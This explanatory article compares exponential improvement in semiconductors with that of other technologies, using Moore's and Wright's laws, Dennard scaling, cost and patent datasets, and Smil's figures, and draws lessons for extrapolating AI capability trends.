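# Do software development, rockets, civil engineering and steel improve exponentially as semiconductors did, and what does this say about extrapolating AI trends?

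## What does "exponential improvement" mean, and why is it asked about AI?

Exponential improvement is improvement by a constant percentage per unit of time. The standard example is the computer chip. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years, and chips kept roughly to that pace for decades. The pattern became known as "Moore's law", and many people soon came to think of technical progress in general this way. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often do the same. They count how many times some measure of AI has already doubled and assume it will keep doubling at the same pace. Sceptics reply that chips were an exception, and that software development, rockets, civil engineering and steelmaking have not improved in anything like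 the same way. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "exponential".

### A constant percentage, fast or slow

Money at a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially, because each year's interest is the same share of a larger sum. In symbols, a quantity that starts at x₀ stands after t years at

x = x₀ × e^(kt)

where e is the number 2.718… and k is a constant. That constant is the log rate, the yearly change in the quantity's natural logarithm. Taking logarithms turns the formula into ln x = ln x₀ + kt, the equation of a straight line. This is why students of technical progress like charts with a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiples. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, is 0.693/k (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). It stays the same however large the quantity has become.

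A quantity improves exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in each period, however small that percentage is, so a field that improves by 2% every year is as exponential as Moore's law. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) repeated the usual definition, that an exponential number "keeps going up faster", which is too loose. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 also go up faster, but their percentage gains shrink, from 21% between the tenth and eleventh squares to 4% between the fiftieth and fifty-first, so their line on a logarithmic chart flattens.

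Almost any steady progress therefore counts, and a bare "yes, it's exponential" conveys very little. What matters is how fast, for how long, and in what unit. Fifty years are enough to show what the speed does:

| Pace | Gain per year | Log rate | Doubling time | Multiple after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 2.7 |
| 10% a year | 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 117 |
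| Doubling every two years | 41% | 0.35 | 2 years | 33 million |
| Doubling every 18 months | 59% | 0.46 | 1.5 years | 11 billion |

Every row plots as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A person would hardly notice the improvement in the top row from one year to the next.

The label "exponential improvement" carries some information, since some technologies have no such trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three energy sources over the long run. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years and ended up roughly where it began. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

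### One pace, two percentages

The last row of the table is easy to misread because a doubling every 18 months is both a log rate of 0.46 and a gain of 59% a year. The pace is the same, but the log rate treats growth as compounding continuously, while the yearly gain compares this December with last December. Writers quote either as "the" rate. Energy scholar Vaclav Smil's essay *Moore's Curse*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives the log rate, "46 percent a year", for the 18-month doubling. Farmer and Lafond give the yearly gain, "about 40%", for a doubling every two years, but list log rates in their table of technologies.

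Mistaking the 46% log rate for a yearly gain and compounding it over fifty years gives a factor of about 165 million, when the true figure is 65 times as large. At 2% a year the two measures are almost the same, so the confusion matters mainly for fast rates like those of chips and AI. When costs fall, the log rate overstates the yearly percentage change. The cost of a transistor fell at a log rate of 0.50 in Farmer and Lafond's data, which is a drop of 39% a year, not 50%.

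Log rates are safer for comparing trends. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law at "2x every 18 months". In log rates, that is 2.30 per year against 0.46, or about five times as fast. As an illustration, Altman gave a 150-fold drop in the price per token (the chunk of text by which AI companies charge) between early 2023 and mid-2024. His tenfold rule would have given a much smaller drop over that period, roughly twentyfold to thirtyfold.

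### How long, and in what unit

No such pace lasts forever. Altman's tenfold a year, kept up for fifty years, would multiply to 10^50, about the number of atoms in the Earth. Growth usually follows an S-curve (or sigmoid) instead, starting out nearly exponential, then slowing and leveling off at a ceiling. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the log rate shrinks in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. At level x it is k × (1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the original log rate. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original log rate, at 10% it grows at 90%, and at 50% it grows at half.

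The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and real data are far too noisy to show the difference. The yearly change in the log cost of transistors averaged −0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so in years within one standard deviation of the average, the cost fell by between 23% and 52%. If the yearly changes are independent, it takes about 23 years of data to bring the standard error of the average down to a tenth of its size.

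Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay of May 2026, concedes that every exponential must flatten but argues that this doesn't tell us when. Official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued. The essay's other case is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limit and the next replaced it. The record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for another generation. A long exponential can be a series of S-curves, in which case its continuation depends on whether someone finds the next one. Improvement can also accelerate, and over very long spans computing has improved faster than any single exponential.

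The choice of what to measure matters as much as the duration of the trend. Transistors per chip doubled about every two years (a log rate of 0.35 per year), while the cost per transistor fell at a log rate of 0.50 per year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) measures 62 technologies by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, but notes that the unit itself changes over time, since a transistor on a modern chip is not the same product as the separate component of the 1950s.

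The difficulty is worse with AI because nobody has a natural unit of capability to count. Altman wrote of "linearly increasing intelligence" whose economic value grows faster than exponentially. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote of an "exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". The two may not disagree. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so the same progress can appear as steady steps on one scale and doublings on another.

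### Moore's law, Wright's law and Sahal's point

In its narrow form Moore's law is about transistors per chip: N = N₀ × 2^(t/2), with t in years. Its general form is a statement about cost that any technology may or may not obey:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Unit cost C falls at a constant log rate m, and the calendar is the only thing that moves it. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had proposed something different in 1936, after noticing that aeroplanes became cheaper as factories built more of them. Wright's law is

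C = B × n^(−w)

where n is cumulative production (every unit ever made), B is a constant, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The resulting percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate.

On the face of it these are rival accounts of what drives progress, time in one case and production in the other. The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that they can amount to the same thing. Suppose that cumulative production itself grows exponentially, at log rate g, so that n = A × e^(gt). Put this into Wright's law:

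C = B × (A × e^(gt))^(−w) = (B × A^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The bracketed factor in front is a constant, so the equation has the form of Moore's law, with m = w × g. The logarithm of cost falls at a constant rate m, which equals the strength of learning (w) times the growth rate of production (g).

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found that cumulative transistor production grew at a log rate of 0.582 a year, doubling about every 14 months. It estimated w at 0.849, so each doubling cut the cost by about 44%. Multiplying the growth rate by w gives 0.494, close to the 0.498 log rate at which cost actually fell. For solar modules, the same calculation gives 0.380 × 0.318 = 0.121, which matches the measured rate to three decimal places. Transistor costs fell about four times as fast as solar module costs because w was about 2.7 times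 as large and production grew about 1.5 times as fast.

Nagy and colleagues checked Sahal's formula on their 62 technologies and found that the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g. This follows mathematically when both trends are exponential, so the empirical discovery was that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. "You wouldn't necessarily expect that", Jessika Trancik, one of the team, told Nature in 2013, in an article that also ran in Scientific American as *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. The economist William Nordhaus cautioned in the same article that only technologies that survive in the market leave a record long enough to study.

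The two laws make different predictions when the growth of production changes pace. If factories suddenly began making solar panels much faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. The database of Nagy and colleagues held no cases that could show which law was right. Causation may also run from cost to production, since cheaper goods sell in larger numbers. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's law.

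AI's "scaling laws" resemble Wright's law. They relate a model's performance to the computing power used to produce it, and in Amodei's account capability rises with computing power, not with the date. Forecasting capability for a given year therefore requires assuming that computing power will keep growing at a constant rate. This is the same step Sahal took, and it has the same weakness. If spending on chips grows more slowly, capability will also rise more slowly over time, even if the scaling law still holds.

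### The dispute over AI trend lines

People who extend AI trend lines use them for planning, much as chip makers used Moore's law. Amodei expects that if the scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer", the result will probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The evidence they most often cite is the time-horizon chart of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which plots the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. They can also point to other technologies. Doyne Farmer, a co-author of the 62-technology study, told Nature (in an article reprinted by Scientific American) that Moore's law is "a much more general thing" than computing.

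The other camp argues that computing misled everyone. "We've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", Bill Gates said in 2010. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprinted a 2005 review that said technical change had slowed to a crawl outside the "narrow sector" of computers and the internet. Smil makes the same argument using crops, engines and steel, and the software engineer Frederick Brooks warned in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" against expecting software to improve as fast as hardware. The roboticist Rodney Brooks includes "exponentialism" in a list of errors about AI, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised. Some critics dispute the evidence from AI itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than extensions of METR's chart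 imply. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) replaces METR's exponential with an S-curve whose steepest point has already passed. Nagy and colleagues quote Gates's remark to correct it. He had called exponential improvement "rare", but it was common in their data. Beer production and offshore gas pipelines also improved exponentially, as in Moore's law, but at a much lower rate.

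## Why did semiconductors improve so fast for so long?

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, onto a thin disc of silicon (a wafer) with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the process repeats for each layer. Each exposure prints all the transistors in the pattern at once, so printing a million takes no longer than printing a thousand. When engineers make the pattern finer, the wafer holds more transistors but goes through roughly the same steps and costs about as much, so each transistor costs less.

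### Moore's argument about cost

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that at any given time a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, so at first the cost of each falls almost in proportion. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond some size the growing share of rejects costs more than the packing saves. The cheapest number of components was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

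Moore had little evidence for his forecast. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew the line through only five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. He did check that the forecast was physically possible. At the precision that factories had already reached, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch. Thermodynamics often limits the yield of a chemical reaction, but no law of nature capped the share of chips that came out working, and raising it took only engineering effort.

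The forecast held for ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then split the growth into its sources. Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips rose about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in the design of circuits and devices, such as using less of the surface for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components.

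The straight line on the logarithmic chart was the sum of three trends. Larger chips contributed 0.19 a year to the log growth rate, finer lines 0.22 and cleverness 0.29, for a total of about 0.7, or a doubling every year. Cleverness had contributed the most, but it was about to run out, because the newest memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as possible. Moore thought it could yield at most another factor of four. Without it, the remaining rate of about 0.4 a year gives a doubling every 1.7 years, not far from Moore's new forecast of a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

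### Why smaller transistors were also faster and cooler

Finer printing made transistors cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. The gains in speed and efficiency follow from simple arithmetic known as Dennard scaling.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens to a transistor when engineers shrink it. In the type they studied, the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the current through a silicon channel on or off. They divided the voltage and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor κ (kappa). They also raised the concentration of impurities, which control how silicon conducts, by a factor of κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move at the same speed through a shorter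 channel.

The current I falls by a factor of κ. So does the capacitance C, the amount of charge that it takes to raise the voltage by one volt, because it is proportional to area (down by κ²) divided by the thickness of the insulator (down by κ). The time a transistor takes to switch is the charge that has to move, V × C, divided by the current:

(1/κ × 1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

Power per transistor is V × I, which changes by a factor of 1/κ². The transistor's area changes by the same factor, so power per unit of area stays constant.

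The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), an American expert report, gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ from one generation of chips to the next:

| Quantity | Formula | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | length × width | 1/κ² | about half |
| Switching time | VC/I | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | VI | 1/κ² | about half |
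| Energy per switching | proportional to CV² | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | VI/area | 1 | no change |

A chip of the same size and roughly the same cost then held twice as many transistors, each of which switched 1.4 times as fast, so it could do 2.8 times as much switching for the same power. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the energy saved on each switch exactly offset the extra energy from having more transistors that switched more often. In most technologies engineers have to trade such gains against one another, but here a single change delivered all of them.

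Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at κ = 5, with an insulating layer 20 nanometres thick instead of 100. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measured curves of the small transistors closely matched those of the large ones. The main discrepancy was that electrons moved about 10% less freely in the small ones.

They also listed what would not scale. As a wire shrinks, its resistance rises by a factor of κ, and signals take as long as before to travel along it. How sharply a transistor shuts off depends on temperature, not on size, so a small transistor at a low voltage leaks more current when it is off. Neither problem mattered much in 1974, but leakage ended the scaling of voltage some thirty years later.

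### What kept the pace going

Transistors could keep shrinking for decades because a transistor in a digital circuit only has to be on or off, which takes no fixed amount of material. Moore noted in 1965 that inductors and large capacitors, which other kinds of circuits need, would not shrink in the same way because they store energy, and storing energy takes volume. In 1975 he judged that the components on complex chips were still far from the limits set by the charge of an electron or the size of atoms.

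When one type of circuit reached a limit, the industry had another to move to. In the early 1980s, chips were getting too hot because their circuits drew power even when they were only holding a value. Designers switched to CMOS circuits, which draw almost no power except when a value is changing. The National Research Council estimated that the switch cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold, though the new circuits were slower at first.

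Computing changed technology several times, from relays to vacuum tubes to single transistors to chips. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. Doubling times had shortened in all six, and a constant percentage growth rate did not fit the data. Two periods of constant percentage growth at different rates fitted about as well as a smoothly accelerating curve, so it is unclear whether computing sped up gradually or in jumps. The accelerating curve reaches infinite performance at a finite date, so it has to break down at some point.

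Chip makers also had a shared schedule. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software from different companies at about the same time, and with a common target, each supplier knew what the others were aiming for. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, by Intel's Bohr (2007), describes how Dennard's rules became the industry's roadmap, with a new generation about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years after that. This made Moore's law self-fulfilling to some extent. But a shared target couldn't remove physical limits. The industry's official 2002 roadmap projected rising clock speeds up to 2016, and actual speeds fell far short.

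Growing sales paid for these improvements. In 1965 Moore predicted that cheap chips would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, and each fall in price did attract buyers for whom the previous generation had been too expensive. According to the National Research Council, makers also kept new processors compatible with old ones, so existing software ran faster without being changed. This gave customers a reason to upgrade, and their money paid for the next generation, which cost more to produce. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the price of a chip factory doubled every three years, which is about tenfold in a decade. Research effort grew as well. Chipmakers could not have covered these rising costs for long if the market had stopped growing.

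### Where the curves broke

The first widely noticed slowdown was in the speed of a single processor. It grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004 (a log rate of 0.46) and about twofold per decade afterward (a log rate of 0.07), according to the National Research Council. The council's chart uses clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, and relies on forecasts for the years after 2010. The number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially throughout.

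The cause was leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off. Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross, and their number depends on the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, and the leakage was then too small to matter, but lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies it by about 100,000. By the generation that the industry labelled 90 nanometres, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, and engineers almost stopped lowering voltages.

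If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of κ reduces the energy per switching only to 1/κ of its previous value, rather than to 1/κ³ as in Dennard's scaling. If each generation of chips still holds twice as many transistors that switch 1.4 times as fast, power per unit of area doubles every generation. Air cooling can handle only about 130 watts per chip, so designers had to stop raising the clock speed.

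Clock speeds had been rising faster than Dennard's rules allowed because designers were cutting the processor's work into shorter steps. At the end of the 1980s one step lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays, and by 2003–2004 only 12 to 25. This made clocks roughly four times as fast, but like part of the growth in components before 1975, the gain could not be repeated. The shorter steps also used a great deal of power. After correcting for better manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its older i486 but drew 23 times the power.

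Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only where programmers can split the work into parts that run at the same time. Semiconductor Engineering compared an Intel processor from 2004 with one from 2014. The newer chip had four cores and about 11 times as many transistors, and used less power, but its clock was only slightly faster.

Improvement in memory had begun to slow earlier. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quotes a standard textbook on DRAM, the main memory of a computer. For 20 years, DRAM chip capacity quadrupled every three years. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Its annual growth rate, in natural logs, fell from 0.46 to 0.35 to 0.17. The amount of DRAM that a dollar bought also grew more slowly. The price of SRAM, the faster memory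 on the processor itself, fell very quickly from 1980 to 1990 and much more slowly afterwards.

Hard disks are not semiconductors, but popular accounts of exponential progress usually include them. Their cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, then stayed fairly flat in Rieber's data. Companies that had planned on ever cheaper storage struggled to offer their services at the prices they had planned, and some could not. The floods explain the jump in price better than they explain why the old rate of decline didn't resume once factories were running again. Rieber found no break in the number of computations a dollar bought, despite the break in clock speed.

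### Which Moore's law still holds

In 2026, the number of transistors per package is still rising, but the number per square millimetre is rising slowly and the number per dollar hardly at all. Computation per dollar on AI chips is still growing almost as fast as transistors per dollar once did.

Density is the easiest to check, because TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, publishes figures for each generation. (Names such as "2 nanometres" are labels and no longer match the size of anything on the chip.) TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation, N2, in the last quarter of 2025, about three years after the previous generation, N3. In *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, Lapedus quotes a TSMC vice president who put N2's chip density at more than 1.15 times that of N3, with either 15% more speed or 30% less power. A 15% density gain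 in three years is about 5% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. At Moore's pace of doubling every two years, density would have nearly tripled.

TSMC doesn't seem to be planning a return to the old pace. Its A14 generation, due in 2028, should have more than 20% higher logic density than N2, and TSMC (2026) expects A13, due in 2029, to reduce the area of a chip by another 6%. Together these would raise density by about 28% in roughly four years, whereas doubling every two years would raise it fourfold.

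On-chip memory (SRAM) has shrunk even less. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in the N3E process, the same as in N5, one generation earlier. TSMC's 2025 design for N2 uses a cell of the same size, though a better layout of the surrounding circuits raised overall SRAM density by about 10%. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, a product manager at the design-software firm Synopsys said that reading and writing require conflicting properties of a cell's six transistors, and that variation between transistors has also become a limit.

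Chip makers get around slow density gains by using more silicon. They join several chips in one package or stack them on top of each other, and 3D InCites expects this to raise the count from about 100 billion transistors on a chip to more than a trillion in a package between 2028 and 2030. Moore's 1965 paper also suggested that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller, separately packaged parts. The number of transistors per package can keep doubling this way, but customers have to pay for the additional silicon.

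Cost per transistor is harder to establish, because manufacturers don't publish their costs and many of the people who discuss them have something to sell. Or-Bach, who runs a company that promotes a rival way of building chips, argued in 2014 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. He has since cited Milind Shah, a Google engineer who said the same at a 2023 conference. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a small gain at N3, which offered about 56% more density for about 35% more money. That is some 15% more transistors per dollar, the weakest improvement in over 50 years.

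Press reports disagree on the price of TSMC's N2 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives $30,000 per wafer, about 50% more than for N3, while PhoneArena later reported a rise of only 10% to 20%. N2 fits 15% more transistors on each wafer, so a transistor would cost about 30% more than on N3 at the higher price, and within about 4% of its N3 cost at the lower prices. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* concludes that cost per transistor was flat for years and is now rising. On any of these estimates, the long decline in cost per transistor has ended or nearly ended. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and in that sense it no longer holds.

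Yet AI chips keep getting better value. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on them has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. The gains come in spurts, as buyers move to each new generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year. Total AI computing capacity has grown faster still, 2.6-fold in a year, because companies are also buying many more chips.

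Nvidia's prices include high profit margins, so part of any change in price-performance may reflect what Nvidia can charge. But if transistors are barely getting cheaper, most of a 37-fold gain must come from how designers use them, for example by giving more of the chip to the few kinds of arithmetic that AI programs use most. Moore would have counted that as cleverness, the part of the trend that he expected in his 1975 paper to end first.

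## How fast do technologies in general improve?

Most technologies with a long enough record improve by 2% to 15% a year, far more slowly than chips did. A few have improved as fast as chips or faster, and some have not improved at all. The evidence comes from records of products' cost and performance, and from patents, which researchers have used to estimate rates where nobody kept a record.

### What a unit costs

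Nagy and colleagues assembled their 62 cost records from research articles, government reports and market surveys. They took every record they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap, included production as well as cost, and kept to a unit with the same function throughout. Farmer and Lafond drew mainly on the same database, added a few sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. For each one they calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, then tested whether an average fall of that size could easily be chance. In 53 cases it could not. Some of their results:

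| Technology | Log rate of cost | Change per year | Time for cost to halve | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 10 months | 13 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | −44% | 1.2 years | 20 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 1.4 years | 38 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | −36% | 1.5 years | 37 |
| Laser diodes | −0.36 | −30% | 1.9 years | 13 |
| Most chemicals | −0.02 to −0.12 | −2% to −11% | 6 to 35 years | 8 to 40 |
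| Solar modules | −0.10 | −10% | 7 years | 34 |
| Cars (US) | −0.08 | −8% | 9 years | 21 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | −2% | 35 years | 79 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | −2% | 35 years | 40 |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +0.13 | +14% | doubles in 5 years | 20 |

The five fastest of the 53 technologies are DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes, and the last three are semiconductor devices. A wide gap separates these five from the other 48. Laser diodes, the slowest of the five, got cheaper at a log rate of 0.36 a year, and polyester fibre, the next fastest, at 0.12. The median rate for all 53 is about 0.07, at which a cost halves about every ten years.

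That median is a poor guide to technology in general, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals. Farmer and Lafond's chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they cover years of the postwar boom and end before the 1973 oil shock. That was a favourable period for anything made from oil.

Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that the standard deviation of the yearly changes was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the log rate. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, and suggested that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. By this rule, a technology improving as fast as transistors should have a standard deviation of about 0.40. Transistors had 0.24, so they were unusually steady for their speed. DNA sequencing had a standard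 deviation of 0.83, nearly as large as its average rate of 0.84, and only 13 years of data. The standard error of its rate is about 0.24, against 0.04 for transistors, so the estimate is much less certain.

### How well a product performs

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his co-workers measured performance as well as cost in 28 technological "domains" (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*). A domain is a set of products that use one body of knowledge to perform one function, such as batteries for storing energy. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, list the log rates of improvement, which run from 0.03 a year for electric motors to 0.65 for sending information through optical fibre. Computer processors (0.36) come seventh, after optical fibre, wireless communication (0.50), MRI scanning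 (0.48), memory chips (0.43), 3D printing (0.38) and CT scanning (0.37). The median is about 0.15, twice the median for Farmer and Lafond's costs.

Part of the difference comes from how Magee's group measured performance. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give the measure for each domain, and several combine many qualities in one number. For 3D printing it is printing speed times the volume the machine can build, divided by the layer thickness, the size of the machine and its cost. The log rates of these qualities add up, as they did for Moore's three sources of growth in components. If each of the five improved at a log rate of 0.075 a year, or about 8%, the combined rate would be 0.38, as fast as processors. Combining them is reasonable because buyers care about all five, but the result is hard to compare with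 a rate for cost alone. The 3D printing rate also comes from only five observations.

Magee's group also fitted its trends only to record-breaking products. This makes sense for tracking the state of the art, but a field that stops breaking records adds no more points, so its plateau never shows up in the rate. Aircraft, measured by passengers carried times speed, improved at 0.12 a year, but the data cover only 1926 to 1975, so they can't show whether improvement continued.

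Most of these trends look exponential, though the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In 28 of the 30 domains that Triulzi and Magee list (the original 28 plus permanent magnets and hybrid corn), a straight line on a logarithmic chart accounts for at least 80% of the variation. The same test gives 87% for the numbers from 1 to 20, which rise by a constant amount and so are not exponential, and seven of the 30 domains fall below that. With so few observations per domain, a good fit shows that performance rose steadily, but it doesn't rule out that the percentage gain was slowly shrinking.

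### What patents can reveal

The 30 domains with measured rates account for less than 15% of American patents. In software and clinical medicine, people have "rarely, if ever" recorded performance over long periods, the researcher Anuraag Singh told MIT News in *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Magee's group therefore looked for a way to estimate a field's rate of improvement from its patents instead of a performance record.

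Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, tested ten patent measures against the 28 known rates of improvement. They assigned a patent to a domain only if both the American and the international classification systems put it in the relevant class. The best measure was the average number of citations a patent received from later patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement. Inventors in fast-improving fields seem to take up one another's work quickly. Two other plausible measures correlated only weakly with the rate of improvement. The correlation was 0.33 for the number of patents in a domain, which could be chance, and 0.20 for the share of citations that went to scientific papers. Benson and Magee warned against concluding that citations cause progress. More probably,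 important inventions that others quickly put to use produce both.

*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) found a better predictor, which accounts for 64% of the variance in the rates. It is based on how central patents are in the network of all American patents, where each patent is linked to the older ones it cites. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it. The paper compares the number of chains through each patent with the number in 1,000 randomised versions of the network, then ranks the patent among those filed in the same year. A domain's score is the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite, so a domain scores highly if it builds on the main lines of invention.

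The group checked these methods in several ways. Benson and Magee randomly split the 28 domains in half ten times, and the correlation for early citations barely changed. It also held when they ended the patent record up to 12 years early. For the centrality measure, Triulzi and Magee fitted the equation to a random half of the domains and tested it on the other half. Barry and colleagues tried a domain outside the original set, hybrid corn. Using field trials and patent documents, they found that yields rose 1.2% to 2.4% a year. The patent-based prediction was 1.5%, but only if they left out patents filed from 2008 onwards, when patenting practice in the seed industry changed.

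Of the 30 final estimates that Triulzi and Magee publish, only 21 are within a factor of two of the measured rate, even though the equation was fitted to these same domains. The estimate for memory chips is almost exactly right (0.45, against a measured 0.43). The estimates for the six slowest domains are all too high, five of them more than double the measured rate, and the estimate for hybrid corn is four times the measured rate. The largest absolute error is for electronic computation, the number of calculations a machine can do per second, which was estimated at 1.02 and measured at 0.33.

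Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, applied the centrality method to nearly the whole American patent system, divided into 1,757 domains. The average rate was 0.19 a year, and 83% of domains were below 0.25. Only 201 domains (11%) were above the 0.365 estimated for chips. Estimates ranged from 0.02 to 2.29 in the preprint and to 2.16 in the published version. The slowest domain was mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal. The fastest 20 were all software domains, and two of the slowest 20 were related to construction.

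The method is useful for telling slow fields from fast ones, but its figures for the fastest are doubtful. A log rate of 2.16 would mean that performance grew almost ninefold every year, whereas the fastest rate that Magee's group measured is a little less than a doubling each year. The estimated rate rises exponentially with centrality, doubling every 11 percentile points judging from the published figures, so small differences in centrality near the top of the scale produce very large differences in estimated speed. The group calibrated the equation on 30 domains, none of them software, and it overestimated the rate threefold for electronic computation, the most central of the 30. The group also has a commercial interest in the method, because it founded a company, TechNext, to sell forecasts.

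*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) uses the same method to estimate improvement rates for branches of AI, on the grounds that there is no precise way to measure and compare the performance of AI methods. Without such a measure, the estimates can't be checked against actual performance.

### Smil's slow world

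In the IEEE Spectrum essay, Smil supported the case against generalising from chips with figures for food, energy and transport, on which modern life depends:

| Measure | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Light per watt, outdoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 3.1% |
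| Speed of travel between continents | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Speed of travel between continents | since 1958 | almost none |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |

Smil concluded that performance gains and cost declines are mostly 1.5% to 3% a year, "lower by an order of magnitude" than Moore's law. If anything, this understates the gap, since the essay's own annual log rate for chips, 46%, is 15 to 30 times as large.

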